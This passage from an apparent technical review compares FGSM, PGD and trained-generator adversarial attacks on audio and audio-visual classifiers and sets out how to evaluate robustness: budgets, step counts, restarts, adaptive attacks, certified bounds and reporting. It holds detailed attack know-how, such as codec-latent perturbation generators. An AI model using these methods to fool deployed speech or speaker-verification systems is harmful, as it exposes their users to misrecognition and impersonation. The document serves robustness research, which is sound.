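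The poor transfer of short PGD runs is partly due to the settings. If PGD starts from the clean recording, two steps of ε/5 can change a sample by at most 0.4ε, which makes the perturbation at least 8 dB quieter than FGSM's. PGD needs five steps to reach a change of ε. Yet in a white-box test on ECAPA-TDNN, two PGD steps caused errors on 90.8% of recordings, compared with 28.2% for FGSM.

Two other speaker studies, both with 100 steps of PGD, disagree with each other. Travers and colleagues found that PGD beat FGSM in white-box attacks but transferred worse, which they attribute to each step exploiting the source model further. Jati and colleagues found that PGD transferred slightly better in both directions between a small convolutional network and a larger network:

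| Victim | Clean accuracy | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 87% | 40% | 36% |
| Small network | 98% | 16% | 8% |

These gaps are small and come from a single pair of models, but they are enough to show that 100-step attacks don't always transfer worse than one-step attacks.

### Models that combine sound and video

*AS2T* found that transfer mostly improved with more steps, but *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* found the reverse in models that classify ten-second clips from both sound and video. FGSM fooled its source model 78.3% of the time and seven other models 31.7% of the time on average. Iterated FGSM transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Momentum slowed the decline, but transfer still got worse with enough steps.

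Adding momentum sometimes weakened the attack. In one test on a model that sums its audio and video features, FGSM succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the version with momentum succeeded about two percentage points less often. The researchers often saw this in models that sum the features. Models that concatenate them were more vulnerable to the version with momentum.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to sound alone. The attacks changed both the sound and the video, and the paper's masking tests showed that the model relied more on the video, so the decline with extra steps may come mostly from the video.

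The study's own attacks also take many steps, and they transfer much better. They apply random transformations to the clip, such as masking and blurring, and add two terms to the loss. One favours features that stay stable over time, and the other makes the network's representations of sound and picture diverge. Together these attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time across all eight models. Computing the perturbation on seven models at once also greatly improved every attack tested, including FGSM. Both approaches make it harder for a perturbation to depend on one model's peculiarities, so the earlier decline seems to depend on what the steps optimise as well as their number.

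### How much comes from energy

FGSM might transfer well because its perturbation is as large as ε allows, so no attack with the same ε can have a lower SNR. Chen and colleagues attribute the cases where FGSM still beats PGD, which occur on some pairs, to its larger perturbation. In their white-box tests, FGSM had the largest L2 perturbation and the lowest SNR and PESQ at the same budget.

The linear approximation gives a rough idea of how much energy matters. Suppose the victim's gradient has magnitude c at each of d samples. The attacker moves every sample by rε, and the direction matches the sign of the victim's gradient at a share p of the samples. The victim's loss then rises by about

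rεcd(2p − 1).

FGSM has r = 1. In *AS2T*, two steps of PGD give r of at most 0.4, so PGD's 2p − 1 would have to be at least 2.5 times FGSM's to do the same damage. If FGSM's signs match the victim's at 54% of samples, PGD's would have to match at 60% or more. With five or more steps, r can reach 1, although samples whose gradient changes sign may still end inside the budget. Lower energy therefore probably explains much of PGD's weakness at two to four steps, but less of it in the cases where FGSM still does better than 30 steps of PGD.

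The same cause could explain part of the decline that Dong and colleagues reported. If they set α = ε/k, as their paper suggests, ten steps would usually produce a quieter perturbation than one.

Energy doesn't fully explain transfer, though. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022), an image study, found a strong correlation between the L2 size of an iterated attack's perturbation and how well it transferred. But with enough steps, iterated FGSM transferred better than plain FGSM, which couldn't happen at the same ε if transfer depended only on energy. Jati and colleagues' result also supports this, since their two attacks had about the same SNR and PGD still transferred slightly better.

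### Contrary evidence from images and related models

Longer runs on images suggest that ten steps are often too few to judge iterated attacks. In *LGV* (2022), iterated FGSM computed on an ordinary network transferred best at around 50 steps for all eight victims. With a collection of saved versions of that network as the source, 50 steps was still about right for victims from the ResNet family, but success on two Inception networks was already falling by then. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 200 steps for attacks without momentum, because stopping early would underestimate many of them. It uses 10 for attacks with momentum, because more steps make them transfer worse. Momentum's advantage in the first ten steps may therefore not last in longer runs, which fits the audio-visual results.

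A recent image benchmark found a large advantage for PGD even with few steps. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors of faked faces and limited every pixel change to 9/255. PGD took only four steps, but each was 4/255, so it could easily reach the limit. The success rates were:

| Victim | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 71.7% | 99.6% |
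| A different architecture | 56.5% | 89.8% |
| A different architecture, on a second dataset | 49.2% | 66.7% |

PGD's perturbation could not have been larger than FGSM's, so extra energy doesn't explain its advantage here. The rates seem to include images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack. This matters most on the second dataset, where the detectors were less accurate before the attack and random guessing between "real" and "fake" would be wrong half the time. The benchmark is still strong evidence against any general claim that one step transfers better, but it doesn't show which attack would transfer better between a given pair of audio models.

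Fitting a perturbation closely to the source model can even help if the target model is closely related to it. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on public speech-recognition models and used them against versions further trained on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the effect often approached that of a white-box attack. The vulnerability persisted even after 1,000 hours of further training, presumably because the new models kept much of what the perturbation exploited. These results don't include FGSM, so they show only that an iterated attack can transfer very well.

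### Trained generators

A trained generator is a network that takes a recording and produces a perturbation in a single forward pass. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, from June 2026, builds one around a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound and reconstructs it. The codec's encoder turns the recording into a compact grid of numbers, called latents. The generator changes the latents to target a chosen wrong label, and the decoder converts the changed latents back into sound.

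The study compared this generator with FGSM and ten steps of PGD. These are the success rates for untargeted attacks, with the time per recording in brackets:

| Task | FGSM | PGD | Codec generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 8.9% (0.95 s) | 45.7% (2.49 s) | 96.6% (0.0067 s) |
| Urban sounds | 44.9% (0.71 s) | 50.1% (1.24 s) | 99.1% (0.0039 s) |
| Acoustic scenes | 84.0% (1.89 s) | 92.2% (6.55 s) | 100% (0.0056 s) |
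| Speaker verification | 9.3% (0.08 s) | 99.6% (1.98 s) | 100% (0.0035 s) |

For targeted attacks on speaker verification, the gap was much wider, at 12.4% for PGD and 99.8% for the generator.

The attacks had different perturbation budgets. FGSM and PGD were limited to ε = 0.01 on the input, while the generator could change each latent by up to 2, which has no fixed equivalent on the waveform. The generator's perturbations could therefore be much larger than PGD was allowed to make, and the results tables include no SNR or listening scores for comparison. Some of the errors could also come from the codec, which loses detail even if the generator changes nothing, but the tables don't include accuracy for recordings that pass through the codec unaltered.

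PGD was also at a disadvantage because its step size equalled its whole budget. For these reasons, the success rates are poor evidence that the generator searches better than PGD.

The speed advantage at the time of use is real, but "single-shot" describes only that stage. The iteration took place earlier, during training, which looks for generator parameters θ that

minimise the average of L(f(D(z + G_θ(z, t))), t) over many recordings and target labels t.

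Here z is the recording's latents, G_θ the generator, D the decoder and f the classifier. The full objective also includes a margin loss and a penalty on large changes to the latents. Each training update backpropagates through the classifier and decoder to the generator. Training optimises one set of parameters, θ, for all recordings, whereas PGD optimises a separate perturbation for each recording.

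Training the generator can take a lot of computation. One pass through the spoken-command dataset's 80,000 training clips needs 80,000 gradients, one per clip, while ten steps of PGD on all 4,273 test clips need only 42,730. The generator is worth training if the attacker has many recordings to alter or must act quickly, as with live audio.

The times in the table are also a poor measure of how long a gradient takes to compute. PGD computes ten times as many gradients as FGSM, but it took 2.6 times as long on spoken commands, 1.7 times as long on urban sounds, and 25 times as long on speaker verification. Much of FGSM's time in the first two tests was probably fixed overhead, so comparing the generator with FGSM there overstates its speed relative to computing a single gradient.

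Training the generator also requires white-box access to the classifier, though it can run without that access once trained. The study leaves transfer to other classifiers for future work, so its results don't show how well the generator would work for an attacker who never had white-box access.

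## Choosing budgets, step counts and restarts for an evaluation

Any attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, so the evaluator's job is to make that bound as tight as possible. Mousavi and colleagues took most of the necessary steps in their October 2026 study of large pretrained speech networks, and their tests are a good worked example.

In the first stage of their defence, they retrain the large network so that perturbations change its hidden-layer activations as little as possible. In the second, they train a small classifier on top for each task and push its decision boundaries away from the clean training clips. Across three networks and four tasks, robust accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 7.5% without the defence and from 29.6% to 72.5% with both stages.

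### The attacker and the range of budgets

The evaluator should settle the attacker's goal, access and budget before running anything, because changing them later makes it easy to pick flattering results. Mousavi and colleagues assume an untargeted white-box attacker who adds a perturbation to the waveform. Their main budget is an SNR of at least 30 dB, which they chose to match earlier attacks on speech recognisers.

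Testing at one budget is rarely enough, because every model looks robust when the budget is very small and fails when it is large. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the budget, since accuracy at a few chosen values may not reflect a model's overall behaviour.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) had this problem. It attacked standardised log-mel spectrograms at ε = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Its robustness score is 1 when an attack does no harm and close to 0 when it ruins performance. Under attacks on the classification loss, all the models scored between 0.83 and 0.89 at the smallest budget and below 0.01 at the three largest. Only ε = 0.01 clearly separated the models, with scores of 0.15 and 0.10 for the two best. The first two budgets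 differ by a factor of ten, or 20 dB, and most of the informative budgets probably lie between them or just above 0.01.

A better plan is to test a few widely spaced budgets on a small set of clips, find the range where accuracy falls, and then test that range in steps of about 3 dB. Mousavi and colleagues used five budgets from 24 to 36 dB on their main network, and the methods ranked in the same order at each one.

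Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes a clip's label. As *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* points out, one run of such an attack gives the whole curve of attack success against ε. For each ε, the evaluator counts the clips whose smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε.

### Steps and restarts

Mousavi and colleagues ran four attacks, each with 50 steps and two random starts, for a total of 400 gradient steps per clip, compared with one for FGSM. They checked that this was enough on their main network, but they don't show the curve or report the same check for their other two networks, which may need more steps.

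The number of steps can matter enormously. *SoundBreak* attacked a model that answers questions about videos by adding one shared perturbation to every soundtrack. One version of the attack lowers the probability of the correct answer. Its success rate depended on the number of updates to the perturbation and the number of clips used to build it:

| Clips used | Success with fewer updates | Success with more updates |
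|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8% (121,000 updates) | 87.0% (372,000) |
| 10,000 | 2.2% (100,000) | 93.2% (500,000) |
| 20,000 | 1.9% (200,000) | 73.6% (400,000) |

An evaluator who stopped at 100,000 updates with 10,000 clips would have concluded that the attack was nearly useless. The paper's main comparison of losses has a related problem. It used 2,000 clips and 300,000 updates for this loss, which succeeded 10.3% of the time and ranked last of seven. With other settings, the same loss beat most of the results in that comparison. An attack on a single clip needs far fewer updates than a shared perturbation, but it too can make little progress at first and then succeed.

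A reasonable way to set the step count is to start at 50 and keep doubling it. The evaluator should count a clip as broken if any run breaks it, so that randomness in a later run can't raise the measured accuracy.

The number of restarts needs to increase in larger jumps, because a slow decline in robust accuracy can look like a plateau. Suppose 5% of the test clips are vulnerable, but each random start has only a 10% chance of finding a harmful perturbation for a given vulnerable clip. Two starts would break about 19% of the vulnerable clips. A third would lower robust accuracy by another 0.4 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise, while going from two starts to 20 would lower it by 3.4 points.

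A much longer attack becomes practical if the evaluator runs it on only a sample of the clips that survived the original attack. For example, Mousavi and colleagues' defended main network had a robust accuracy of 66.7% on spoken requests. Suppose an evaluator attacked 100 randomly chosen survivors with 1,000 steps from five starts. If none broke, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the longer attack would break fewer than 3% of all survivors, so the 66.7% would be at most about two points higher than the accuracy under that attack. If ten broke, it would be roughly seven points too high.

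### Step size

A flat curve can also come from a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on image classifiers trained to resist attacks, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Whatever the step size, the loss tended to level off below what APGD reached. APGD reached a higher loss at every step count they tried, from 25 to 1,000.

APGD's step size depends on the planned length of the run. A 50-step run halves the step size earlier than a 100-step run does, so the first 50 steps of the longer run are a different and usually less refined attack. To plot accuracy against the number of steps, the evaluator has to run APGD separately at each length.

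For ordinary PGD, the evaluator should vary the step size and the step count separately. Heinrich and colleagues used ten steps of size α = 2ε/10 from one random start. These steps add up to 2ε, so a spectrogram cell that starts at −ε can reach +ε only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

Raising the step count under the rule α = 2ε/k would not remove this limit. To test convergence more clearly, an evaluator could keep α at ε/5 and run the attack for 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, then repeat the 80-step run with α at ε/10 and ε/20 and from several starting points. If the scores stay the same across all these runs, ten steps were enough.

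The test would matter for only some of Heinrich and colleagues' results. A score below 0.01 can hardly fall further, and at ε = 0.001 the loss is probably close enough to linear for ten steps to suffice. The score of 0.15 at ε = 0.01 is less certain, especially because they trained the model with FGSM, which can produce misleading gradients. Their main finding is that adversarial training improved performance on clean recordings from new places by up to 10.5% in relative terms, and this result doesn't depend on the attack.

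### Several losses and an adaptive attack

The bird-sound study also shows why testing with one loss isn't enough. Heinrich and colleagues ran a second PGD attack, designed to change the network's internal representation of the sound as much as possible without using the labels. At ε = 0.01, their most robust model scored 0.89 under this attack and 0.15 under the attack on the classification loss. At ε = 0.05, the scores were 0.56 and less than 0.01. Both attacks used the same budgets, steps and starts, so an evaluator who ran only the second would have thought the model fairly robust. Pal and colleagues' speaker-recognition networks also resisted an attack of this kind much better than attacks that used the labels.

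AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard suite for image classifiers, combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a different loss.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

The second loss avoids a numerical problem. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 1,000, its labels stay the same, but the probability of the correct label can round to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero. Croce and Hein's loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the scale cancels. In its untargeted form it is

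−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It needs at least three classes, and the targeted form needs four. For a detector that only separates real speech from fake, the evaluator has to use another loss, such as the plain difference between the two scores.

AutoAttack fits speech recognition less well. Nafez and colleagues could use only two of its four parts, because a transcript has no fixed list of class scores and no single decision boundary. They adapted Square Attack by changing patches of the spectrogram and converting the result back into sound. In their transfer tests on three models in each of two languages, this reduced version was never the strongest of the eight attacks. Their own 50-step attack beat 1,000 steps of plain PGD in four of the six cases. But on one Portuguese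 model, plain PGD raised the word error rate to 25.3% and the 50-step attack raised it to only 21.7%, so it is worth running both.

A standard suite also isn't tailored to the defence under test. Mousavi and colleagues based two of their attacks on the argument for their own defence. The label can't change if an attack moves the network's representation of a clip by less than the distance from the clean representation to the nearest decision boundary. They therefore designed one attack to maximise this movement and the other to push the representation towards a boundary.

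Their other two attacks are APGD with the cross-entropy loss and an attack that shapes the perturbation with a model of hearing. All four compute gradients through the whole system. Robust accuracy on three of the tasks, with both stages of the defence on Wav2Vec2, was:

| Attack | Spoken keywords (%) | Intent of a request (%) | Speaker identity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 69.5 | 73.1 | 40.5 |
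| Towards a boundary | 68.4 | 68.3 | 42.2 |
| Largest movement | 76.7 | 84.6 | 51.8 |
| Shaped by hearing | 79.5 | 86.3 | 53.0 |
| Worst case for each clip | 67.4 | 66.7 | 37.7 |

The movement attack was weak on every task, because moving the representation a long way parallel to a decision boundary doesn't change the label. The distance an attack moves the representation isn't a reliable measure of robustness either. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the part of training that preserves the original network's behaviour, attacks moved the representation even less, but robust accuracy fell by 30.3 points.

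The psychoacoustic attack was the weakest of the four. All four have the same 30 dB limit, so if only the psychoacoustic attack succeeds on a clip, the other three failed to find a perturbation that their limit allowed.

### Counting the worst case for each clip

The last row of the table counts a clip as robust only if it survives all four attacks. On intent, APGD alone gave 73.1%, 6.4 points too high compared with the 66.7% in that row. It was 2.1 points too high for spoken keywords and 2.8 for speakers.

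Even the lowest figure in each column is too high, as it was for the emotion task, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each clip.

The same rule applies within a run. If step 12 of an attack changes the label and step 50 changes it back, the clip is vulnerable. The software should save the perturbation from step 12 or end the attack at that step.

Clean clips that the network misclassifies also can't count as robust, even if a perturbation happens to correct the label. The defended network misclassified 8.4% of the clips before any attack, and the attacks broke another 24.9%, so 33.3% aren't robust.

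This count needs a right or wrong answer for each clip. Heinrich and colleagues used recordings that can contain several species and measured how well a model ranks all the recordings for each species, so a clip's effect on the ranking depends on the other clips. For such a measure, the evaluator can keep each clip's highest-loss perturbation and compute the ranking once at the end, although this may not give the worst possible ranking.

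Mousavi and colleagues also trained the small classifier three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 points, so differences of about a point between models mean little. They ran the first stage of the defence only once for each network, so these figures leave out any variation from that stage.

### Checks for a faulty attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, gives several signs that a defence is misleading the attack. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), which applies them to an image defence, checks that:

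- iterated attacks beat FGSM;
- white-box attacks beat black-box attacks;
- attacks with gradients beat attacks without them;
- a larger budget helps the attacker, and an unlimited budget gives the attacker complete success.

Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks. If an iterated attack does worse than FGSM, they suggest plotting its success rate against the number of steps, as well as the attacker's progress on a single input. If progress often reverses, a smaller step size may help.

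*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows how researchers can explain away a failed check, using the example of Sabre, a published defence that broke after a correction to one line of code. Sabre's developers had said that iterated attacks would beat one-step attacks only if the iterated attacks left already misclassified inputs unchanged. That may well be true of their software, but the remedy is for the attack to keep any misclassified input it finds, as in the previous section. They also said that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model. A white-box threat model includes these attacks, because an attacker who can compute gradients can also attack without them.

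The check on larger budgets works because true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Let A(ε) be the set of all perturbations of size at most ε, and take two budgets ε₁ < ε₂. Every perturbation in A(ε₁) is also in A(ε₂), so any clip that is robust at ε₂, meaning it keeps its correct label under every perturbation in A(ε₂), is also robust at ε₁. Robust accuracy can stay level, for example once it has reached zero. The same argument works for an SNR limit, where a lower limit allows a larger set of perturbations.

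Measured accuracy can still rise with the budget, because the search at ε₂ may miss a perturbation that the search at ε₁ found. The evaluator can correct this by counting a clip as broken at every budget above the smallest one at which an attack broke it. The corrected curve can never rise, so the evaluator should also publish the uncorrected curve, where a rise shows that the attack missed perturbations.

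*SoundBreak* describes its own results as violating this pattern. It reports success rates that rise with the budget, from 49.2% at ε = 0.3 to 51.89% at 0.7 and 73.51% at 1.0. The full curve could fall only if the success rate at the fourth budget, 0.5, were above 51.89% or below 49.2%. The paper says that the budget of 0.7 underperforms and suggests that some budgets allow perturbations that are both stronger and easier to find.

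The proof implies that an attacker with ε = 0.7 could reuse the perturbation from a smaller budget and do at least as well, so a drop at 0.7 would come from the search rather than the model. Different starting points could explain it, because each run started from a recording of bells clipped to its budget, and *SoundBreak* found that success rates were sensitive to the starting point. The stopping rule could also have contributed, because each run ended when the loss hadn't improved for ten passes through the training clips, which shows only that the run had stalled. Finally, the attack optimises its loss on one set of clips and *SoundBreak* measures success on another, so a lower training loss doesn't guarantee more success in the test. Running the attack from several starting points at each budget would show whether the 2.7-point difference between 0.3 and 0.7 is larger than the variation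 between starts.

Two SNR levels are useful reference points for the check with an unlimited budget. At 0 dB, the attacker can turn any clip x into silence by adding −x. The classifier gives silence a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. At −3 dB, the attacker can replace x with another recording x′, because ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √2 · ‖x‖₂ for uncorrelated clips of equal energy. Robust accuracy should then be zero or very close to it.

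Even a 3 dB budget limits what a defence can achieve. The average of x and x′ is within that budget for both clips, and the classifier can give it only one label, so if the clips have different correct labels, at least one of them is vulnerable. If a test set can be divided into such pairs, a measured robust accuracy above 50% at 3 dB means the attack has missed some adversarial examples.

These limits don't apply to *SoundBreak*, because a single shared perturbation can't cancel every soundtrack and the model can still answer some questions from the picture. Success below 100% at a very large budget therefore doesn't indicate a fault there.

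### The cost of a thorough test

Iterated attacks are much more expensive than FGSM. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, counted the gradient computations per batch that six attacks needed on classifiers of environmental sounds:

| Attack | Gradient computations |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| BIM, stopping at the first success | 59 to 841 |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 110 to 941 |
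| JSMA | 91 to 801 |
| DeepFool (seeks a small perturbation) | 46 to 761 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1,149 to 4,879 |

All six attacks fooled the classifiers at similar rates, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues averaged those rates over many settings and put no common limit on the size of the perturbation. Without that limit, FGSM can make up for a poor direction with a large ε. The counts are useful for planning, but the fooling rates don't show which attack is strongest at a fixed budget or whether the extra computation is wasted.

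Evaluation usually requires a manageable amount of computation compared with training a robust model. If the test set is a tenth the size of the training set, using 400 gradients per test clip is equivalent to using 40 per training clip. Three passes of adversarial training with ten-step PGD require about 33 gradients per training clip, so the evaluation requires only slightly more computation than training.

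The evaluator can also save computation by running each attack only on the clips that survived the earlier ones. On the intent task, the boundary attack left 68.3% of clips correctly classified. If Mousavi and colleagues had run it first and skipped the clean errors, the other three attacks would have run on at most 68.3% of the test set, and the average number of gradient steps per clip would have fallen from 400 to below 300. The final figure would be the same, up to random variation, but the evaluation would not give a separate score for each attack. On an undefended model, the first attack breaks nearly everything, so this method saves much more computation.

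FGSM is still useful when time is short. It quickly shows whether gradients reach the waveform through every stage of preprocessing. It also makes a good first attack, since any clip it causes the model to misclassify needs no further testing. If the model still classifies only 6% of clips correctly after FGSM, the evaluator already knows the model isn't robust at that budget. FGSM can also help reveal gradient masking. The bit-plane study checked that the loss under FGSM rose steadily with ε, and the two-sample example from earlier would fail this check, because its margin falls at first and then rises again.

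One-step attacks can also be useful in training when robustness isn't the main goal. Heinrich and colleagues used FGSM in training to save time, and their best model's average performance on clean recordings rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

### Certified accuracy

A plateau shows that a particular search has stopped finding new failures. Every run may share the same fault, such as the inaccurate gradients that may have affected the AudioPure tests. To rule out attacks that nobody has tried, the evaluator also needs a lower bound on robust accuracy.

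Randomized smoothing gives such a bound. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the recording many times and returns the label that wins most often. If that label has a probability p above 1/2, no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins on 69% of noisy copies has a radius of 0.25, and one that wins on 93% has a radius of about 0.75. The guarantee works because a small perturbation barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the votes stay the same.

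Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test clips that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least R. Wu and colleagues estimated it for AudioPure on spoken digits, using 100,000 noisy copies per clip. Because they estimated p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. The SNRs below are for a one-second clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.063:

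| L2 radius | SNR | Certified accuracy, σ = 0.5 (%) | Certified accuracy, σ = 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 30 dB | 40 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 24 dB | 35 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 18 dB | 21 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 14.5 dB | 13 | 8 |

At almost the same L2 limit, 0.253, AudioPure had kept 84% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD. The 84% and the certified 40% come from different systems, so they can't be combined into a range for AudioPure's true robust accuracy. The 84% was measured on the ordinary purifier, which adds a little noise. The certificate is for a smoothed version that adds noise about eight times as strong as speech at a level of 0.063, so it labels only 45% of clips correctly even without an attack.

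The smoothed version's robust accuracy at radius 0.25 is at least 40% and at most 45%, which is its accuracy at radius zero. So the evaluator can choose between a system with a narrow guarantee and low accuracy, and one that seems much better but has no guarantee. The certificate also covers nearly all L∞ perturbations up to 0.002 on a one-second clip, since these have an L2 size of at most 0.253. It doesn't cover louder perturbations or filters that exceed its L2 limit.

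Mousavi and colleagues' condition that r must be less than m would also be a certificate if r were the largest movement that any allowed perturbation could cause. But they measured movement only under the attacks they ran, and they use r and m as diagnostics.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to rerun the test and judge how hard the attacks searched. A report therefore needs:

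- The attacker's goal and access, and whether gradients passed through all preprocessing and every part of the defence.
- The measure of size, whether it applies to the waveform or the spectrogram, the scale of the values, and whether padding counts towards the SNR.
- Every budget tested, and the average SNR that the perturbations actually reached.
- For each attack, the loss, the number of steps, the step size as a fraction of ε, the starting point and the total number of runs. "Two restarts" could mean two runs or three.
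- The rule for stopping, and whether the attack keeps the best perturbation it finds or the last one.
- For a defence that uses randomness, the number of random runs averaged for each gradient and the rule for deciding that a clip is broken.
- Clean accuracy, robust accuracy under each attack, and the worst case for each clip, with the number of clips and the variation between training runs.
- Accuracy against the number of steps and restarts for the defended model, including the longest attack on surviving clips.
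- The results of the checks for a faulty attack, including any that failed.
- The total number of gradients per clip.
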